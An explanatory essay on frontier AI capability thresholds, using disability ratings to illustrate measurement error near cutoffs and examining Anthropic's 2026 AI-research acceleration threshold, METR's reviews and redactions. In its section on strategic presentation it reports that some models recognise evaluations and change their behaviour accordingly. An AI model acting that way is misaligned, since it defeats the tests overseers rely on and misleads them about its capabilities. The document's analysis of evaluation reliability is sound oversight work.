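# Capability thresholds for frontier AI: what disability ratings show about reliability near a cutoff

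## From a measured score to an obligation

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a developer's own policy, or a law, places extra duties on the developer, such as tighter security, limits on who can use the model, a published report or a halt to training. Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models began writing down such thresholds in 2023. Disability systems have used similar thresholds for much longer. A doctor examines a claimant, officials turn the findings into a percentage, and a claimant who reaches a set percentage receives a pension or a lump sum. In both cases, a large consequence depends on a measurement that contains error, and the error does most harm close to the cutoff, the value at which the entitlement or obligation begins.

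### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for the automation of AI research. Companies adopted these policies voluntarily, but lawmakers have since built on them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and describe its thresholds. A developer that breaks its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)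 that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

The core of a framework is a conditional promise. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states its general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until they are ready. In the paper's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the developer to offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can do neither should not keep the model.

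The developer evaluates the model, compares the result with the threshold and adds safeguards if the model has reached it. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether it has, in which novices try to build and release a real weapon with the model's help. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions on chemistry and biology, and reason that a model that fails them could hardly replace an expert adviser. Passing proves much less, because answering the questions is easier than helping a novice build and release a weapon. The Carnegie paper therefore allows a "buffer", under which safeguards start when the tests suggest that the capability is near.

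Reaching a capability threshold does not by itself determine whether a model can be released. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a sequence in which a developer that finds a dangerous capability then asks whether its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The developer therefore has to measure both the model and the safeguards, and it can get either measurement wrong.

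Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold may not be deployed until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risk. At "Critical", the safeguards must also meet that standard during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, "may" meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Because of that possibility, the company required its strictest security for work on Astra.

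Frameworks differ in how precisely they define the condition that triggers an obligation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of July 2026) has a table matching capability thresholds to mitigations, but acknowledges that the company cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. It calls instead for a strong argument that the system is safe. This leaves room for judgement, and the policy acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Stelling and colleagues, at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, found similarly loose definitions across the industry. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

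### How a disability rating works

When a bricklayer damages a shoulder, a doctor records the history, measures how far the arm lifts and turns, and looks at the scans. In some disability systems, the doctor then uses the tables in a rating guide to convert these findings into a percentage of impairment. A statute sets the payment for each percentage, for example nothing below a certain figure and a lump sum or weekly payments from there on. Other systems rate the loss of earning power instead. The doctor estimates what work the bricklayer could still do and for how many hours, and an official compares the wage for that work with the wage before the injury. The percentage is the share of income lost, and a statute sets the percentage at which a pension begins and how large it is.

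In either family the number looks more exact than the judgement behind it. Nobody can observe an ability to work directly, and much of the evidence for pain is what the claimant reports. AI capability can't be observed directly either. Evaluators see what a model did in a test, with a certain prompt and certain tools, and infer what it could do when other people use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that capability is itself only a proxy for risk, and training compute, which some laws use because it is easy to count, is a more distant one. Sometimes the quantity does not yet exist. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that when Anthropic declared its threshold for AI-accelerated research met in November 2026, it relied on what it expected from future models.

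Examiners can make mistakes in both disability rating and AI evaluation, and competent examiners disagree about cases near the cutoff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

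Finally, both the claimant and the developer have a stake in the result. The claimant may gain or lose an income, and a developer whose model crosses a threshold faces extra expense and delay. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work being monitored. Developers also usually test their own products, and seven of the twelve companies in the survey by Stelling and colleagues scored zero on involving internal auditors. One of several limits to the comparison is that a claimant normally wants a high rating and a developer a low one, but both have reason to care about the last few points before the cutoff.

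### The error in a score

Test theory starts from a simple model:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the score that error-free measurement would give, or, put differently, the average of endless repetitions of the same test on an unchanged person or model. The error varies from one occasion to the next, averages zero and has no connection with the true score. It follows that the variance of observed scores (the square of their standard deviation, SD) is the variance of true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share of the total that true differences account for. The errors account for the rest, a share of 1 − reliability, and taking the square root gives their typical size:

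standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

A test with a reliability of 0.89, which most test users would call good, has a standard error of about 5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 15.

A case 3 points below the cutoff, tested once with that instrument, scores above the cutoff only if the error exceeds +3 points, which is 0.6 of a standard error. If errors follow the normal curve, that happens about 27% of the time. If two examiners test the case independently, the chance that exactly one of them scores it above the cutoff is 2 × 0.274 × 0.726, or about 40%, even if both do their work well.

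The figures fall quickly as the true score moves away from the line, on either side of it:

| Distance of true score from cutoff | One test lands on the wrong side | Two examiners disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 42% | 49% |
| 3 points | 27% | 40% |
| 5 points | 16% | 27% |
| 10 points | 2% | 4% |
| 15 points | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The chance that a score falls on the wrong side of the cutoff depends on the distance from the cutoff in standard errors, so whether a case is borderline depends on the instrument as well as on the person or model under test. Raising the reliability to 0.96 lowers the standard error to 3, and the case 3 points below the cutoff then crosses it 16% of the time instead of 27%. Averaging four independent tests with the original instrument would give 12%. Neither remedy helps a case exactly on the cutoff, which has an even chance of scoring on either side however good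 the test is.

A rule-maker who fears one kind of mistake more than the other can add a guard band, a margin below the cutoff within which the obligation already applies. With a 5-point band, a model whose true capability lies exactly at the cutoff escapes the safeguards 16% of the time instead of 50%. However, a model 3 points below the cutoff, which does not need the safeguards, is now subject to them 66% of the time. The Carnegie paper's buffer is effectively a guard band. Such margins are easier to announce than to verify. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's public change log that an early version called for a sixfold "scaling buffer". In October 2024 the company admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin and that its techniques could not confidently predict it.

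### Reliability, agreement and validity

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different examiners give the same case the same rating. Researchers can measure it with Cohen's kappa or the intraclass correlation. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree on categories, such as "above" and "below", beyond the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The intraclass correlation applies to scores on a continuous scale and measures the share of their variation that comes from real differences between cases rather than from the examiners or random noise.

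Both figures depend on the mix of cases as much as on the raters' skill. If two examiners rate only cases 3 points below the line, with the same standard error of 5 as before, they agree on 60% of them. Two people who rated cases "above" at random 27% of the time would also agree on 60%, so kappa is zero. If the same examiners rate a mixture of plainly healthy and gravely ill people, kappa approaches 1. A low figure from a sample of appeals, where hard cases are concentrated, is therefore weak evidence of how the same doctors perform on ordinary claims.

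AI evaluations often lack even this much information. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the field. Some widely used benchmarks score with a single fixed rule, so there is no second rater whose agreement could be measured. Caban proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model may be deployed. Alpha is related to kappa but works with any number of raters.

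A cutoff needs measurements that are valid as well as reliable. A reliable measurement gives the same answer when repeated, and a valid one measures what its users take it to measure. Two doctors with a good grip meter will get nearly the same reading from the same hand, but may still learn little about whether the patient can hold down a job. Caban cites a starker case from a study of agent benchmarks, in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking test. A fixed scoring rule would award those passes every time.

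The same distinction helps explain why Anthropic (2026), when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, admitted that its pre-set capability levels had been "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, yet the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Running them again would not have helped, because the doubt was about what a pass meant.

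Validity can also be poor because errors lean in one direction. Such errors don't cancel out over many tests, although the simple model assumes they do. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort used to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation, such as clumsy prompts or withheld tools, can lower scores, while memorised test questions can raise them. Suppose that a model's true score is 3 points above the cutoff and that weak elicitation takes 8 points off every result. With a standard error of 5, a single test places the model below the cutoff 84% of the time. Two examiners who share this bias agree in 73% of cases, compared with 60% if neither were biased, but when they agree they are nearly always wrong.

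### Bright lines and graded obligations

So far the cutoff has been a bright line, a single value at which the whole obligation or benefit applies. The alternative is a graded obligation, which grows with the measured value, in small steps or continuously. In an invented pension scheme with a bright line at 50, a claimant rated 50 or higher receives 1,000 a month, and one rated below 50 receives nothing. Under a graded schedule, the monthly payment is 25 for each point above 30, reaching 1,000 at a rating of 70.

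| Rating | Bright line | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 375 |
| 49 | 0 | 475 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 55 | 1,000 | 625 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The claimant from earlier has a true score 3 points short of 50, measured with a standard error of 5. Under the bright line, this person is owed nothing but has a 27% chance of receiving 1,000 a month by mistake. Under the graded schedule, the same person is owed 425, and the payment is typically about 100 too high or too low.

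Grading does not reduce the total error. If true scores lie evenly along the scale, the two schedules misdirect exactly the same amount of money, because errors act on the same total rise in payments under any schedule that climbs from 0 to 1,000 without dipping. A claimant with a true score of 40, for example, is almost safe from error under the bright line but receives an amount that is off by about 100 under the graded schedule. Grading replaces a few large mistakes with many small ones, which is better if one error of 1,000 does more damage than ten errors of 100. That seems likely for a person's income.

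The bright line also gives claimants and insurers far more reason to fight over a single point, because moving from 49 to 50 adds 1,000 a month under the bright line and 25 under the graded schedule. A schedule with a few broad steps falls in between, since it has several cutoffs and each adds less to the payment than the bright line does.

Most capability thresholds are single cutoffs or a short series of levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. Anthropic suggests in its July 2026 policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds below the one for automated research, with less demanding versions of the same mitigations. That would move towards grading obligations by capability, but how far this can go depends on the duty. A developer can monitor more or less of a model's activity and test it more or less often, but it cannot partly release a model's weights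 once anyone can download them.

### Four questions about cases near the line

Anyone who sets a cutoff needs to know how often two qualified examiners put the same case on opposite sides of it, and whether they differ because of the case, the instrument or their own habits. The worked example gives a baseline for how much disagreement near the cutoff follows from arithmetic alone. Disagreement well beyond that baseline needs another explanation.

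Another source of error is strategic presentation, in which the party being rated, or someone acting for it, behaves in a way that moves the measured value towards the result they want. A claimant can exaggerate, and a developer can test half-heartedly. The AI model itself may also contribute. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific review, reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Repeating the tests does not average out these effects, so the error model above understates the problem wherever strategic presentation is common.

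Borderline results raise the questions of who decides, on what evidence, and which side the uncertainty counts against. Anthropic reports that it applied the safeguards even when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, so the uncertainty counted against the developer. It adds that this uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other developers and governments to do the same. A disability claimant with a borderline result commonly has to prove the claim, and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

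The remaining choice is between a single cutoff and an obligation that increases with the score. Mathematically, a graded obligation should lower the stakes at any one point and spread small errors over many more cases. We can't calculate how examiners, claimants and developers will behave once the schedule changes, so we have to look at systems that have tried grading.

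## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a threshold for when AI starts to speed up AI research dramatically. In 2026 the company's figures came within a few hundredths of that threshold. METR saw the same figures and described them differently, and in November Anthropic declared the threshold met. The disputed quantity is a rate of progress, so its measured value depends on the choice of baseline.

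### What counts as meeting the threshold

Anthropic defines the threshold broadly, as AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Its examples include energy, robotics and weapons development. For now the company assesses only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields and partly because faster AI progress would make every other danger in the policy arrive sooner.

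Under the version in force since 8 July 2026, there are two ways to meet the threshold. The first is substitution. Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that likely relate to the automation of research. Nearly all of the argument in 2026 was about this second route, which has four conditions:

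- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in aggregate AI capabilities at double the baseline rate.
- The doubling must hold against two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
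- The trend, if it continues, must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means fitting two baseline years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings three times as much training compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is what a developer gets out of the same compute. Together they make a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold scaleup and not an 18-fold one. More generally, for a year at *r* times the baseline rate:

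effective scaleup = 9^*r*

An acceleration of 1.97 would give a scaleup of about 76, compared with 81 at the threshold. A year at 1.97 would produce about eleven fewer days of baseline progress than a year at double the baseline rate.

The conditions have different standards of certainty. Attribution to AI need only be plausible, while further acceleration must seem likely. The policy sets no standard of certainty for the doubling itself and no limit on how far into the future expectations may extend.

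### What a crossing requires of Anthropic

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or selling models. The company plans to log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to make systematic assessments of how its models behave and run ambitious security research projects. It will report on these efforts, with review by at least one outside party. The security projects began well before November, since Anthropic recorded in April 2026 that it had already launched them.

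The policy also recommends a far more demanding standard for the whole industry. A developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that its models do not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even in the hands of its own chief executive or a team backed by a leading state. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic thinks this would require security at roughly the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five levels for protecting model weights. It writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

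Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, its term for one that crosses this threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can make the strong argument. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make the argument, it will match their standard or wait until it can. Neither promise applies when rivals are close behind and less careful, although Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider a pause in cases the promises do not cover.

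### How the wording changed

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, for fully automating entry-level research work, and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. By 10 February 2026, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but it added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments more subjective than it would like.

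Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole scheme with version 3.0. The new acceleration test was whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic also separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. It had previously committed to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but it now argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite published the same day, anticipates that the move away from hard commitments will upset some readers and points out that the company could always revise the policy.

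Readers then noticed that the new test could refer to doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, on 2 April, and called the change a clarification. But a calculation by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, shows that the two meanings are very different.

In Anthropic's own example, compute and algorithms each contribute a factor of three to a normal year's progress, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the required speed-up of algorithmic progress at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. That progress depends on computing power for experiments as well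 as on researchers' labour. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two inputs matter equally and the pace rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster. Allowing for that, Cotra's rough guess is that doubling overall progress now requires a tenfold boost to researchers.

In the same model, if AI only doubles researchers' productivity, algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2) and, with compute growing as before, overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast. On these assumptions, the meaning Anthropic rejected would have put the cutoff at a speedup of about 1.2 times in overall progress, instead of the 2 times required by the meaning it confirmed.

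Version 3.4, on 8 July, addressed the case where AI assistance only offsets a slowdown. Suppose AI research would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy discoveries were gone, and AI assistance restored the old pace. Progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but a graph of it would show a straight line. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because there could be a strong argument for expecting such a trend to continue rather than accelerate. It said it wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at a growing rate, and admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revised test detects an upward bend in the trend, so a developer could remain below the threshold while the line stayed straight, even if half its progress came from AI systems, with whatever loss of human oversight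 that involved.

### The February report and its staff survey

Version 3 also commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months. In the first report, published in February 2026, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of staff about their use of Opus 4.6.

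METR reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and concluded, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A large part of the problem was the survey. METR objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and noted from its own earlier research that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. This error favoured Anthropic's case if, as seems likely, the question was whether the model could do a researcher's work. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had considered full automation but overlooked the substantial acceleration that could come before it.

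METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Given only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. A measure of inter-rater reliability would count the two organisations as agreeing, because it compares only their ratings and not their reasons.

### "Less than 2" and "roughly 2"

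The second risk report came out in August 2026 and covered February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems. The company's best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused commentary on the report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

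Without useful tests, Anthropic turned to indicators of its own research speed, which it said publicly pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner records that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. But it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

The private version of the report was more equivocal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but also quotes Anthropic's concession that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to this version, published its review on 5 November. It calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative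 than "less than 2". The suggestion is a good one, because "less than 2" would be equally true of 1.2, which is not a borderline case.

METR thought a crossing by 15 July was plausible, but Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned against it. The two organisations therefore held similar views on whether the threshold would be crossed by then, but differed on how much of the doubt to show.

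### What METR's range measures

On the same day METR published a second and larger document, on the pace of research at Anthropic in October. Its staff had worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, with a total effort of about two and a half full-time people, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main estimates, which are easy to confuse with one another:

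| Estimate | What it describes | What the spread covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise | METR's overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026, relative to March 2024–October 2025 | Informal doubt, with no confidence level |
| 1.9, from 1.5 to 2.8 | Growth in a combined benchmark score since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 95% confidence interval |
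| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same growth under alternative methods of analysis | Choice of method |
| 1.4 | The same growth when models from all developers are included | Single figure |

The benchmark score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Its 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty can put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. More testing would narrow the interval but would not reduce the uncertainty from this assumption.

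The estimate also depends on which models go into it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that it rose from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's earlier system cards (the documents developers publish with new models) to 1.9 once METR added recent models that the company had used only internally. Mowshowitz thinks a reader who had only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. METR gives two possible reasons for the much lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

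In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model boosted their own work about twelvefold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it measures productivity, which version 3.1 had excluded. The estimate is at least consistent with Cotra's guess that doubling overall progress takes a tenfold boost.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it believes that other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

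### How likely was a crossing at 1.97?

Suppose the best estimate of the acceleration is 1.97 and the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. Ratios are easiest to handle as logarithms, and on that scale 1.97 falls almost exactly in the middle of the range, because the square root of 1.3 × 3 is 1.975. Suppose also that the range has a 95% chance of containing the true value and that the errors follow the normal curve:

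standard deviation = ln(3 ÷ 1.3) ÷ (2 × 1.96) = 0.213

distance from estimate to threshold = ln(2 ÷ 1.97) = 0.015

The threshold is then only 0.07 standard deviations above the estimate, and the chance that the true acceleration exceeds 2 is about 47%.

The inputs to this calculation come from different documents. The 1.97 is METR's reading of one indicator in the August risk report, which covers the period to July. The range of 1.3 to 3 comes from the October assessment and describes progress on well-specified tasks three months later. METR gave that range no confidence level. Mowshowitz labels it "CI", for confidence interval, but the only 95% interval among these figures is the narrower one around the benchmark estimate. The missing level barely affects the result, which is 48% if the range has an 80% chance of containing the true value and 49% if it has a 50% chance.

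The benchmark estimate gives a similar result. The chance of exceeding 2 is around 40% if the curve is centred on 1.9, and 56% if it is centred on about 2.05, the midpoint of the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 on the logarithmic scale. All these figures cover only the doubling. The conditions on attribution and further acceleration can only lower the chance that Anthropic had met the whole test.

To conclude with 95% confidence from an estimate of 1.97 that the true value was below 2, an evaluator would need a 95% range no wider than about 1.93 to 2.01. METR's benchmark interval is some seventeen times wider on the logarithmic scale. Under the error model described earlier, two independent measurements, each with a 47% chance of landing above the line, would fall on opposite sides of it about half the time. METR and Anthropic worked from much of the same data, so the fact that both leaned against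 a July crossing is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would have been.

### Two statements in November

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a public share offering on 26 October. Zinner compared the original filing with its two amendments. In the original, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also deleted the statement that none of its current models had been designated as exceeding the threshold.

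The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

These statements are compatible because they cover different things. The card assesses one model, which fails the substitution test. The filing is about acceleration, which can only be shown across a series of models. Anthropic can also meet the acceleration test without having observed a doubling. In a hypothetical case where progress so far has run at 1.9 times the baseline and forecasts for the next models imply 2.3, the company expects a doubling and so meets the test, even though every existing model remains below the threshold.

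Anthropic says it counts expectations because much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark trend changes only after faster research has produced finished models, so a company that waited for the change would impose its safeguards late. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the August decision harder to understand. The phrase "observe or expect" had been in force since July, and in the private report Anthropic already thought it plausible that the acceleration exceeded 2. Perhaps it did not expect a doubling then, since it believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The November filing does not identify the future models, the acceleration expected from them or the date, so outsiders can't tell what changed.

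A developer near a cutoff does not always want the lower reading, and Anthropic's share offering gave it reasons to declare the threshold met. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the offering could be the largest ever. A company that sells shares can be sued if its prospectus leaves out a serious risk, and some investors may welcome the news that its AI is speeding up its research. The cost of safeguards is a reason not to declare the threshold met. The public documents don't show how much any of these considerations counted.

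The determination also shows a gap in the policy. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a highly capable model. If Anthropic meets the threshold because of what it expects from future models, it may not yet have a model that crosses it, so on a literal reading the review may not be required. METR has reviewed the research sections of both 2026 reports anyway. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body, can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

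### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's publications. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

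The effect differs across the conditions of the acceleration test. Outsiders can examine part of the evidence for an observed doubling because METR published its benchmark analysis. An expected doubling rests on forecasts, and Zinner notes that METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not communicate. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing. Whether the trend will lead to further acceleration depends on possible bottlenecks, and Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those too. The least public evidence is therefore available on the points that the November determination needed.

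Anthropic's reason has some merit, since a recipe for faster AI research could spread the danger the policy is meant to contain. But it is a reason to keep the details from competitors, and a regulator or an auditor bound to secrecy could see them without that risk. Mowshowitz suggests the blunter remedy of having Congress subpoena the company.

### Did Anthropic move the line?

On 6 November, four days before the determination, Cotra concluded from METR's published assessment that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra had not seen the unredacted version. The weak point in this reading is the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's threshold is double the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Brinsa relays METR's caution that Anthropic's progress may have been relatively slow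 for a stretch before late 2025. If so, doubling METR's baseline would fall short of doubling the policy's.

Mowshowitz instead complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection in the August report but leaves its conclusion unchanged. The public "less than 2" fits that description, given the private wording about plausibly exceeding 2.

Both criticisms reflect a suspicion that a company will rewrite a threshold as it gets close, and the dates lend this some support. Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 two weeks after admitting that it could hardly rule out having crossed it. In April it chose the higher of two possible meanings for the new test, and in July it excluded a case in which AI doubles progress but the trend stays straight. None of these changes made the threshold easier to meet, and version 3.0 also reduced what the company had to do once it met the threshold.

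Anthropic was probably not determined to stay below the threshold. It logged each revision publicly with its reasons, and four months after the last one it declared the threshold met based on expectations, although the observed figures would have let it hold back. The weaker consequences are harder to dismiss, because declaring the threshold met is easier when doing so triggers plans and reports instead of a binding duty to reduce the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* defends the change, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new risk reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

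## Biological and cyber capability thresholds

Biological and cyber thresholds depend on what other people could do with a model, or on what the model could do to other people's computers, whereas the threshold for AI-accelerated research compares a company's progress with its own past. Developers can test something close to the real danger in cybersecurity, because a model can attack a copy of a web browser without harming anyone. They can't do the same in biology, so the tests there are much further from what the threshold describes.

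### How three companies word their thresholds

Most of these thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much a model improves what someone can do. Anthropic's current wording dates from July 2026. OpenAI's comes from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The latest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, came out in April 2026.

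| | Weapons, lower level | Weapons, higher level | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | Substitute for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon | No threshold in the policy's table |
| OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables "novice" actors to create known threats | Critical: enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the production cycle without human intervention | High: remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Critical: find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
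| Google | Tracked: uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Critical: uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Critical: "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale |

None of the three attaches a number to "significantly", "meaningful" or "sufficient". Suppose one model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% and another raises it from 20% to 30%. The first triples the chance, while the second adds five times as many successes per hundred attempts. Two careful examiners could disagree about which model helps more significantly, even if both measured correctly. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to look for the bottlenecks in a cyberattack where AI could give "meaningful uplift", which narrows the search but doesn't specify how much uplift is meaningful.

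"Novice" is defined almost as loosely. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. A biology graduate with a year in a laboratory and a software engineer with no laboratory experience could both fit Anthropic's description. Google's weapons thresholds refer to "low to medium resourced actors", which describes the actors' resources more than their education.

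The baselines differ too. OpenAI measures assistance against the tools available in 2021, and Google against a world without generative AI. Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 as a baseline for its higher weapons threshold but gives none for the lower one. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as models improve. A model slightly better than last year's may add little to what people can already get but still help a novice far more than the tools of 2021 did.

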